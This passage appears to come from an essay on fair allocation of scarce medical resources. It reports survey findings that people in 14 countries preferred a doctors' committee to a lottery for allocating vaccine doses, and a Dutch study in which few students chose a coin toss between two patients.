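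Public acceptance may be a greater obstacle. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would hold a lottery, and the other half read that a committee of independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. The committee scored higher in every country, although average agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

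This comparison doesn't isolate people's dislike of chance, because the committee also promised more benefit from the same number of doses. An earlier Dutch study that Thomas and colleagues describe comes closer. Students imagined two patients who would both die without the only available hospital bed. Most considered the two equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin, and the others picked one of the patients themselves. People could therefore resist a lottery even between B and C, where it doesn't reduce the expected number of lives saved.
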